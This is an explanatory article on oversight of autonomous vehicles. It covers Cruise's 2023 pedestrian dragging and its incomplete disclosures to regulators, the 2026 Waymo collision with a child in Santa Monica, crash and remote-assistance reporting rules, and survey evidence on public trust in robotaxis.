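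The evidence also conflicts on whether the remote team influenced the car. Cruise's notes for a planned NHTSA briefing included a proposed explanation that remote staff had classed the crash as minor, which made pulling over the correct response. Two weeks later, Cruise told the California DMV that the car had moved on its own and that remote staff gave their input after its final stop. The second account fits the logs much better, because the car set off again less than two seconds after the impact, hardly enough time for a person to watch a recording and classify the crash.

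The car took about seven seconds to stop after it started moving again, so a remote worker who understood the situation at once and had a stop button might still have shortened the dragging by a few seconds. But a company can't rely on that, and the car's first decision after an impact has to be safe without human help.

Remote staff were more useful later. At 9:37 pm, about eight minutes after the crash, they began speaking to first responders through the car. The responders told them several times to disable the car and make sure it wouldn't move while the woman was underneath.

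### What Cruise didn't tell the regulators

Cruise sent workers to the scene within 15 minutes. One of them photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled after hitting the woman. He was told to bring his phone to a Cruise facility instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel. He believed this was to protect her privacy. The pictures reached the company's database in the early hours of the morning.

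At 3:45 am, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before that day's meetings with regulators. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. The press team kept telling journalists well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately, although senior members of the team knew by then that it hadn't.

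Cruise planned to rely on a 45-second video to explain what had happened in its meetings with officials. In a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". During the meeting with NHTSA, the video kept cutting out on Wood's home connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA received the complete video that afternoon.

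NHTSA requires companies to report what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first written report, which a paralegal drafted, left out the dragging. A week later, the same paralegal reported that there was nothing to update. Cruise added the dragging on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

The DMV and Cruise disagree about what the DMV saw on 3 October. The DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped. Cruise denied withholding any footage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns*. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but a search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it.

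Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. But Cruise and GM had hired the firm, and it didn't interview the regulators. It also heard second-hand accounts of an employee who was relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. Even if everyone at Cruise acted in good faith, officials shouldn't have had to spot the most important fact about a crash in one of nine small pictures on a shared screen when someone from Cruise could have told them.

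Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The silence also had a practical consequence, because a regulator who doesn't know that a car moved with a person underneath can't ask whether the rest of the fleet would do the same. Cruise's own engineers raised that question on 3 October, when they asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify grounding the fleet, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

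In November, Cruise recalled its software after all. The update was meant to make a car stay where it was after a crash like this one instead of pulling over.

### The collision in Santa Monica

A Waymo that hit a child in January 2026 behaved differently. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the crash happened on a clear morning outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was driving at 17 mph with nobody aboard. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went around its front and ran into the road from behind a large SUV.

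The Waymo braked, but the right side of its front hit the girl. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The girl reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

Waymo said the car had slowed to less than 6 mph before it touched her. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If so, the car's quick braking mattered a great deal, because a vehicle carries more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. The NTSB confirmed the 17 mph but gave no speed at impact.

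The comparison also depends on the model's starting conditions. The model presumably starts with a human driver in the same place at the same speed and calculates how soon that driver would brake. A careful human who saw children getting out of cars might already have been driving more slowly. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The NTSB is still investigating, and NHTSA opened its own evaluation five days after the crash.

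Nobody in Michigan could have prevented the collision, but the agent there could get help to an empty automated car that had just hit a child. The agent could also wait to move the car until the girl was out of the way, and according to the NTSB, she had walked clear before it went to the kerb.

### When should a car stay where it is?

After most crashes, pulling over is sensible because it clears the lane for other traffic and protects the passengers from a second collision. It is dangerous when somebody is under the car or close beside it, and sensors that have just stopped detecting a person may not show whether that person is there.

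Waiting for a human to check is usually a small risk by comparison. In the earlier example of a busy ring road, 1,000 vehicles an hour used the lane and one driver in 10,000 failed to notice a stationary car in time. Waiting one minute there carries a risk of

**1,000 ÷ 60 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.17 percent**

If a second collision would do about as much harm as dragging somebody, the car should wait whenever the chance that a person is underneath is higher than 0.17 percent. The chance is probably lower than that after a bump between two cars on an empty road, so the car can pull over at once, but it is far higher after any impact with a pedestrian. On a slow city street, where a stationary car is less of a hazard, waiting makes sense even when the chance is below 0.17 percent.

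Cruise's car could have followed a rule of this kind with its existing sensors, because its software already treated the unidentified object it had hit as a vulnerable road user. The car drove on because the software allowed that after a side impact, even when the object might be a person. A simpler instruction, to stay still after any impact with a possible person until somebody has accounted for them, would have kept the car in place even though the software was wrong about which side of the car was hit.

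The software could also use a person's disappearance as a clue to where they are. Cruise's car had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute before the crash, then lost track of her at the moment of impact. When a person disappears next to a car that has just registered an impact, one of the most likely explanations is that they are underneath it.

A remote agent may be able to see that a child has walked to the kerb, as in Santa Monica, but the cameras may not show the space beneath the car. If the agent can't find the person who was hit, the car should stay where it is until someone at the scene has looked. It should move sooner only if staying is likely to kill someone, such as on a railway crossing with a train coming.

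None of the seven companies' letters to Markey, including Interiano's, explains how a car checks for a person underneath before it moves. Taken literally, Waymo's statement that its cars pull over with or without confirmation describes what Cruise's car did. But in Santa Monica the Waymo stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb only after an agent directed it there, so the company presumably makes an exception after its car hits a pedestrian. It is unclear what the exception is, and whether it still applies when the software doesn't detect that the car has hit someone.

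The general standards don't resolve this either. SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition ideally places the car outside the travel lane. At the time of the Cruise crash, California defined the term as a "low-risk operating condition" that a car resorts to when its automated driving fails. An engineer could read both definitions as encouragement to leave the lane, but neither requires the car to check first whether anyone is in the way.

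Before it would reinstate Cruise's permits, the DMV asked the company to analyse whether the car's movement after its first stop was an unreasonable risk, and to show how it had tested any changes. Regulators could ask every company the same question before it carries passengers, and ask it to demonstrate how its car responds to a dummy lying in front of it, beside it and underneath it.

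## How often do people have to step in?

No company or regulator publishes a full count of how often people correct automated cars. American regulators collect reports of crashes, test drivers taking over, and driverless cars that stop and stay put, and the companies publish their own safety figures. Each of these sources gives only part of the answer, and most exist for other purposes, such as finding defects.

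### Crashes, but not close calls

The broadest American record comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021. A crash can qualify if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and reduced what companies must report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about the paperwork involved, explains the current requirements.

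| What happened | Car with an ADS | Car with driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, and the car hit something, was the only vehicle involved, or probably suffered or caused more than $1,000 of damage | Report the following month | No report |
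| Somebody intervened and there was no collision | No report | No report |

According to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, companies no longer have to report some minor crashes, for example when another vehicle hits an automated car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no serious consequences. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the cars improved.

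NHTSA expects reports of about 5,425 ADS crashes and 3,704 driver assistance crashes a year. These figures don't show that driverless cars crash more often, because companies have to report much milder crashes for them and also know more about those crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the data, explains that the maker of an assisted car may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes than a competitor only because it hears about more of them.

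Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. In its 2026 notice, the agency declined to start collecting mileage or near misses, mainly because of the extra work for companies. It describes the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare technologies, and it can still ask for mileage when it investigates. The decision is defensible for an agency looking for defects, but it means NHTSA doesn't count successful corrections.

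Even when a crash does appear, a company can ask NHTSA to withhold whether the car was inside its operating domain and the written description, which might show whether anyone tried to intervene. In letters that Senator Markey published with Interiano's, Waymo and Zoox told him they don't request confidentiality for their descriptions. Zoox added that its reports would mention any part its remote staff had played.

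### When a test driver takes over

California has come closest to counting corrections. A *disengagement* is the end of automated driving during a trip. Since 2014, the state has required companies with testing permits to report disengagements in which a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or other concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, about twice the 4.5 million in California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

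Nuro reported 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. A year earlier it had averaged 2,044 miles between disengagements. Consumer Watchdog treats the change as a bad sign, and it may be one, but the average would also have fallen if Nuro had moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. A company can raise its average by testing on easier streets or telling drivers to take over later, so judging companies by this figure could discourage drivers from stepping in to prevent crashes.

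The DMV says it didn't design the reports for comparing companies. By 2020, the companies were questioning the value of the data, which Claims Journal (2020) called the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

The reports also leave out most of the driving that matters to passengers. They cover neither commercial service under a deployment permit, such as Waymo's paid trips, nor driver assistance. Tesla has logged no autonomous test miles in California since 2019, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*, so the state's figures don't include any of the times Tesla's customers correct FSD.

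### What would have happened otherwise?

A disengagement doesn't show that harm would have followed, because safety drivers usually act before anyone can tell. Engineers try to answer the question afterwards by replaying the scene in simulation:

1. They take the car's recording of the scene up to the moment when the driver took over.
2. They remove the driver's steering and braking and let the software drive a simulated car from that moment.
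3. They move the other road users as in the recording, or use a model of how people would respond to the simulated car.
4. They check whether the simulated car hits anything, and how hard.

Schwall and colleagues at Waymo applied this method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) to the 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in Arizona with safety drivers in 2019. They counted 47 collisions and minor contacts. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 happened only in simulations that removed the driver's intervention. By this estimate, safety drivers prevented a contact about once every 210,000 miles. The figure is old and is weak evidence about today's software, but it comes much closer to measuring what the drivers achieved than a count of disengagements does.

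Whether a simulation shows that the safety driver needed to step in depends on how the simulated people behave. If a real pedestrian stepped back because the driver braked, a replay that copies the pedestrian's movements will show the software driving past safely, even though the pedestrian would have been in its path without the braking. A model in which pedestrians jump aside too readily will also make the driver's help seem unnecessary. A replay that checks only for collisions will count driving through an empty closed lane as harmless, so it should also check for broken traffic rules.

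California is replacing its disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The DMV's new rules, adopted in April 2026 and taking effect in stages, require companies to report system failures, immobilised driverless cars, hard braking and miles driven. Companies must also answer police notices of traffic violations within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

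The new data should make it possible to calculate how often commercial robotaxis become stranded per mile, which the old reports didn't allow. But the rules may miss silent failures, because a test driver's takeover will count only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. A broken sensor clearly qualifies. If every component works but the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, a company might classify the takeover as precautionary, and the error would not be recorded.

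The hard-braking measure avoids some of this judgement because nobody has to decide whether the braking was necessary. The DMV's February proposal covered test cars that slow by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on roads with limits of 35 mph or higher. But a car that drives smoothly into roadworks won't trigger the measure.

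### Stops and complaints

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates robotaxis as a passenger service and keeps separate records. The CPUC noted that its earlier rules didn't require details of incidents without a collision, such as *stoppage events*, in which a car isn't moving when it should be. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* now requires companies to describe collisions, citations and stoppages trip by trip, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*.

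Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, an unofficial summary of these filings, covers Waymo up to the last quarter of 2025. Waymo completed 95.5 percent of the 3.9 million trips customers requested in that quarter. It recorded 7.1 collisions and 13.0 complaints per 100,000 completed trips, or roughly 260 collisions and 480 complaints in total. Neither number measures how many errors people noticed. Passengers may complain about things other than driving, such as a dirty seat, and may not report a strange turn.

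Data on stoppages would be more informative, but outsiders can't always see it. Filings may leave out trip details or whole tables of numbers while the CPUC reviews confidentiality claims, according to Platform Aeronaut. Waymo at first claimed confidentiality for data on its stoppages during the San Francisco power cut. It later released the data voluntarily, but said it wasn't giving up the same claim for its quarterly reports.

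City records don't provide the missing data. SFMTA and San Francisco's emergency services told the CPUC in a filing that the city's records couldn't give a comprehensive view of how the stranded cars had affected emergency response. Firefighters who move a robotaxi on the way to a fire have little time to record it.

### The missing figures on remote help

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned declined to say how often remote operators help their cars. His office argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the cars are, especially at Tesla, whose operators can drive a car remotely.

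Nuro gave security and privacy as its reasons, and Tesla gave trade secrets. May Mobility wrote that, without standard definitions, the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. That is true, but the lack of standard definitions is also a good reason for a regulator to set them.

Waymo made the most substantial argument, writing in its letter that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers, so the raw number isn't material to the system's performance. It also said that requests per mile had fallen over time and the details would help its competitors.

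Waymo is right that a count of requests would exaggerate how much its cars depend on people. A car that requests help early and often may need less of it than one that sends a request only when it is stuck. But Waymo could publish a better measure, since it already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

In 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that this was how often the cars opened a session with remote staff, and that many cars resolved the problem before a human looked. He said the cars received remote assistance for 2 to 4 percent of driving time. The two figures make the same service look very different, and readers could judge them only because both were public.

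We can set a rough limit for Waymo from its staffing. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time, and its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week:

- Agent hours per week: 70 × 168 = 11,760.
- Miles per agent hour: 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 = 340.

If each answer takes 30 seconds, agents who never paused could answer one request for every 2.8 miles the cars drive. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would answer one every 28 miles. Both rates are compatible with everything Waymo has disclosed, so we can infer very little from its staffing about how often its cars need help.

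A useful publication would track each request from the car's first message to the outcome, and include the cases in which the car sent no request. The figures below are invented to show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Events per million miles | Invented figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The car sends a request | 100,000 | How often the software is unsure or wants confirmation |
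| An agent answers before the car resolves the question | 20,000 | The agents' workload |
| The answer changes what the car does | 5,000 | How often human judgement affects the driving |
| The answer is wrong | 100 | The agents' reliability |
| The car waits in traffic for over two minutes | 50 | Whether there are enough agents |
| A worker has to collect the car | 10 | The limits of remote help |
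| A passenger, officer or bystander reports an error first | 5 | Some of the errors the software missed |

A critic could truthfully say that this fleet asks for help every 10 miles, and the company could just as truthfully say that people change the fleet's driving only once every 200 miles. Publishing the whole table would settle that argument. The last row is the smallest but matters most for judging whether people catch silent failures, and none of the seven letters includes anything like it.

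Even an answer that changes the car's behaviour may not have been necessary, since the car might have worked out what to do by itself a few seconds later. Companies could check this by replaying a sample of these cases in simulation, as they do with disengagements. They could reasonably object that releasing every log would expose trade secrets, but a yearly figure for each row would reveal much less than the breakdown by city and hour that Waymo keeps.

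### Errors in no record at all

None of these measures includes an error that nobody noticed. It is sometimes possible to estimate how many such errors there are by comparing two sources, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose that school bus cameras film 40 illegal passes by robotaxis in a year, and that the company's own search of its logs finds 60, including 20 of the 40 on film. The search found half of the filmed violations, so it probably found about half of all violations:

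**60 ÷ (20/40) = 120**

The two sources together contain 80 different violations, so an estimated total of 120 leaves about 40 that neither recorded. The estimate assumes that the sources miss violations independently. If both mainly catch the obvious ones, they will overlap more than independent sources would, and the true total will be higher than 120.

Another method is to have people review randomly chosen trips, including those on which nothing seemed to go wrong. This is slow. If a car makes a visible error every 10,000 miles, reviewers must watch about 300,000 miles of video to find 30. At 20 mph that is 15,000 hours, or a year's work for about eight people, who would have to stay alert through long stretches of faultless driving. Software could pick out suspicious trips, but reviewers would again tend to miss errors on the trips it didn't flag.

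### More crashes, fewer per mile

The California DMV (2026) had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026, but that total alone can't show whether the cars are getting safer, because a growing fleet can have more crashes simply by driving more miles. If a company's crashes rise from 10 to 30 in a year while its mileage rises from 1 million to 4 million, its crash rate falls from 10 to 7.5 per million miles.

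The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but their crash rate per million miles has been falling. The rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to take a Waymo, but the total matters to the city's ambulance crews, who have to attend three times as many Waymo crashes if the same share of them needs an ambulance.

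Rates based on small counts are also uncertain, so a company could announce an improvement that was only luck. In the invented example, the rate fell by a quarter, but with only 10 crashes in the first year, the data would be compatible with anything from a fall of about 63 percent to a rise of about 53 percent.

The most detailed published comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). It compares Waymo's crashes up to January 2025, taken from NHTSA's data, with human crash rates for the same areas and types of road. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo had 96 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98 percent). Kusano and colleagues found no type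 of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than humans.

Waymo employs researchers on this study and supplied the mileage, though outsiders can check the crashes. It is harder to account for the many minor crashes that people don't report to the police. Any comparison requires an estimate of how many are missing from the human figures, and if that estimate is too high, Waymo will look safer than it is. This matters less for serious crashes, because police usually learn of them. The study also ends before Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with humans on freeways.

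Waymo has since claimed 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. Its letter to Markey gives no confidence interval. For example, if human drivers would have had 30 such crashes and Waymo had 3, the interval would run from about 71 to 98 percent, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

Koopman and other critics have objected that Waymo has driven too few miles to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate we would expect about 1.5 deaths in Waymo's 127 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 22 percent chance of no deaths over that distance. Critics also question comparing Waymo with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

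Despite these objections, there is still evidence that Waymo has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. But Waymo's crash rate, like Tesla's figures for FSD, doesn't separate the software's performance from the actions of people who correct it or get out of its way. Suppose that two fleets each crash once per million miles. In that distance, the first fleet makes 100 dangerous errors and people prevent 99 of them from causing crashes, while the second makes two and people prevent one. Only the first fleet is likely to have many more crashes when its agents are overloaded.

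A crash rate also leaves out errors that don't end in a collision. The Los Angeles Times reports that, according to Waymo, the construction zone incidents that led to California's freeway ban involved no injuries or collisions. The miles those cars drove in the closed lanes slightly lowered Waymo's crash rate, because they added distance without adding crashes.

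## Do reported incidents lower public trust?

Reports such as the widely shared videos of Waymos in closed freeway lanes could easily put people off automated cars. It is hard to establish whether they do, partly because pollsters ask about several different things and often call them all trust.

*Trust* is the belief that a car will drive safely when you can't control it. *Stated willingness* is whether people say they would accept a ride, and *use* is whether they ride. Someone may trust driverless cars but live in a town without any, or may not trust them but take one at two in the morning because no other car is available.

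In a YouGov poll of 1,002 American adults, 22 percent said they would trust a driverless taxi a great deal or a fair amount, and 74 percent said they would trust it little or not at all. In May, YouGov asked 1,112 adult citizens whether they would want to ride in a driverless car (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). Thirty-two percent said they definitely or probably would, and another 4 percent said they already had. Some people may therefore be willing to ride in a car they don't much trust, although the polls' samples and wording differ.

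Americans' impression of Waymo declined during 2026 even as more of them considered using it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026).

### What Americans say

*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a large Pew Research Center survey. The table compares its results with those of YouGov's May poll, Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025), and the American portion of an eight-country YouGov study reported in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026).

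| Source | When | Sample | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist Poll | July 2025 | 1,542 | How likely they were to try a self-driving taxi, if available | 56% not very likely or not likely at all |
| Bishop | February 2026 | 5,119 | How comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car | 23% at least somewhat comfortable, 71% not |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 1,112 | Whether they would want to ride, given the opportunity | 32% yes, 55% no, 4% already had |
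| Auto Express | Published late 2026 | Not given | How comfortable they would feel riding in a self-driving car | 31% comfortable, 63% not |

The rows don't establish a trend, because Pew and YouGov offered different answer choices and recruited different people. Comfort appears to have risen from 23 to 31 percent during a year of bad news, but a pollster has to repeat the same question to detect a change.

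Surveys disagree even about how many people have ridden in an automated car. Pew's figure is 5 percent. TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, based on a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, puts it at about 7 percent. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18 percent of people in a study by Cox Automotive, which serves car dealers, said they had used a robotaxi.

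The Cox figure is hard to believe as a national estimate. The USC Schaeffer Center (2026) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, and only 5 percent had used such a service in the period the researchers asked about, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Cox may have recruited people with an unusual interest in cars, or some respondents may have counted a ride in a friend's Tesla.

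People may also oppose robotaxis for reasons other than safety, such as job losses. In YouGov's May poll, 51 percent opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, and 59 percent named job losses as a disadvantage, the same share that named technical malfunctions. In Britain, 73 percent are uncomfortable riding in a driverless taxi, and Auto Express reports that people there worry most about jobs.

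### Does riding in one change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more positive about the cars than people who haven't. Pew found that 40 percent of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of other people. In a study by the market research company J.D. Power (2024), 76 percent of robotaxi riders were confident in fully automated cars, compared with 20 percent of people nationally who hadn't ridden in one. TBD National Center found that having ridden was the strongest predictor of comfort.

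These differences don't show how much a ride changes anyone, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to get into one. Suppose that 7 percent of adults are very comfortable with driverless cars to begin with, that 30 percent of these people take a ride, that only 3 percent of everyone else does, and that nobody's opinion changes:

- Riders: 7% × 0.30 + 93% × 0.03 = 2.1% + 2.8% = 4.9% of adults.
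- Share of riders who are very comfortable: 2.1 ÷ 4.9 = 43%.
- Share of non-riders who are very comfortable: 4.9 ÷ 95.1 = 5%.

This almost reproduces Pew's results, although riding has no effect in the example. In reality, riding probably has some effect. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83 percent of the riders in Cox's study said their view had improved after a ride. In J.D. Power's 2023 study, 47 percent said they had gained trust during a ride. But both figures rely on people's memories of what they used to think, and riders who had a frightening trip may be less inclined to fill in a survey.

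Seeing the cars in the street may also raise trust. In J.D. Power's 2024 study, 34 percent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident in them, 14 percentage points more than non-riders nationally. But the companies chose those cities, and people in San Francisco may have been keener on new technology before the first Waymo arrived. A company could test whether riding in the cars raises trust by offering free rides to a random half of the people who apply for them and surveying both halves a month later.

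### Before and after Tempe

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has run the longest useful series of surveys asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In January 2018, two months before the Tempe crash, fear was easing. *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 20 million more American drivers would trust such a car than a year earlier.

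Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* reports the change in trust after the crash. Later measurements are in Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride | Events since the survey above |
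|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Fatal crashes in Tempe and in a Tesla |
| Early 2019 | Over 70% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | Investigations of Tesla's Autopilot |
| 2024 | 66% | The Cruise crash in San Francisco |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

The share of drivers who told AAA they were afraid of self-driving cars rose by ten percentage points after the Tempe crash. If AAA interviewed about 1,000 drivers each time, as it did in 2025, chance alone could account for only about four of those points. The share had hardly fallen a year later, so if reported crashes caused the rise, their effect lasted at least that long.

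But fear rose more from 2022 to 2023, by 13 points, and no single event comparable to Tempe explains that increase. This should make us less sure that one crash caused all of the earlier rise. We also can't separate Tempe's effect on the 2018 figure from that of the Tesla crash that followed within days.

The survey series shows no visible effect of the Cruise crash. Fear was two points lower in 2024 than in 2023. The share of drivers who said they would trust a self-driving car was 9 percent in both years and rose to 13 percent in 2025, according to Auto Service World. Given the sample sizes, the crash is unlikely to have raised fear nationally by more than about two points, unless something else lowered it at the same time. A yearly national survey would not detect an effect that was confined to San Francisco or faded within weeks.

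Social media can reveal faster changes. In *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (2021), Praveena Penmetsa and colleagues compared tweets from before and after the two crashes of March 2018 and found the later ones more negative. This is better evidence of a change in the conversation than of a change in opinion, because a fatal crash also changes who is talking. People who had never mentioned driverless cars may join in, making the tweets more negative even if enthusiasts haven't changed their views.

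Researchers can isolate the effect of a report by choosing at random who reads it. Emily Anania and colleagues did this in *The effects of positive and negative information on consumers' willingness to ride in a driverless vehicle*, published in 2018. Negative information made people less willing to ride, while positive information made them more willing. The researchers measured willingness immediately after people read the information, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect lasts or influences decisions about real rides.

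### The incidents of 2026

It is too early to know how the closed lanes, the school buses and the freeway ban have affected public opinion. YouGov's May poll ended two weeks before Elliot Slade's ride, and Pew's ended in February. Longer-running surveys don't suggest a collapse. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026. That period includes the Cruise crash, but most of it came before the freeway incidents. *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov, 2026) reports that J.D. Power's index of confidence in automated cars hadn't moved in two years, even though the share of people who could correctly define full automation had risen from 43 to 58 percent.

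YouGov can better test for an effect, because its BrandIndex tracks opinions of brands every day. It could compare the weeks before and after 18 May, when cars entered closed lanes, and do the same for November. If it also tracks Zoox, it could check whether opinions of Zoox fell even though its cars weren't involved.

A crash by one robotaxi company seems likely to lower trust in the others. Kathleen Rizk of J.D. Power told F&I Magazine that most people are unfamiliar with robotaxi brands and have no clear picture of any of them. Someone who can't tell Cruise from Waymo can't hold only Cruise responsible. *Algorithmic Transference* (Chiara Longoni and colleagues, 2023) found that people who read about a failure by one government algorithm generalised it to other algorithms more readily than they generalised one official's failure to other officials. Nobody appears to have measured how much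 the Cruise crash damaged trust in Waymo, so this effect remains a plausible guess for cars.

### Why more trips don't prove more trust

Waymo's business kept growing through these incidents. It provided about 50,000 paid trips a week in May 2024, seven months after the Cruise crash, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. That number rose to over 400,000 in February 2026 and over half a million later that year, so the crash didn't prevent a tenfold increase in Waymo's trips, whatever its effect on public opinion.

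Still, if every customer took one trip a week, half a million weekly trips would come from only about 0.2 percent of American adults. The increase since February could come from 50,000 people each taking two extra trips a week. It could be that none of the 71 percent of adults who told Pew they would be uncomfortable has taken a trip.

The customers aren't typical either. YipitData (2026), which studies emailed receipts, compared 268 people who had started using Waymo with 9,493 Uber riders in the same cities who never had. In the first half of 2025, the Waymo group took 22.8 ride-hailing trips per person, compared with 12.9 for the Uber group. A company can grow for quite a while by serving frequent riders like these, without winning over people who are nervous about automated cars.

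Growth also depends on supply. Waymo has expanded from a few markets to 15 since 2024, and people who gain access to the service and try it may trust it no more than before. *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber*, a Romanian report from Știrile ProTV, cites Yipit's estimates that Waymo's share of ride-hailing spending in its service areas fell in established markets between January and June 2026, from 16 to 15 percent in San Francisco, from 17 to 15 percent in Los Angeles and from 19 to 16 percent in Phoenix. Yipit warns that the share can appear to fall when Waymo expands into neighbourhoods where few people use it yet.

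A fall in trips is equally hard to interpret. Waymo's trips in California averaged about 315,000 a week in June, 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The dip coincided with the pause in freeway service after the May incidents. The videos may have frightened off some customers, but the simpler explanation is that a trip across the Bay Area took much longer without freeways. In September, with freeway service restored, Waymo had its busiest month yet in the state. If fear did keep people away, most of them soon came back or others took their place.

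### Whom do people blame?

How a report affects trust in a car depends partly on whether readers blame the car. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human.

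*Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Peng Liu and Yong Du, 2022), however, found that participants blamed automation more than a human who had caused an equivalent crash. The two findings may be compatible, because the first concerns how people divide blame when a human and a machine are both at fault, and the second compares crashes caused by only one of them. Together, they don't support a general claim that people judge machines more harshly or more leniently than humans.

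When a supervised car crashes, there is always a human who can be blamed. Niek Beckers and colleagues studied this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, also from 2022. Participants held the driver responsible even when they recognised that the automation had left the driver less able to prevent the crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

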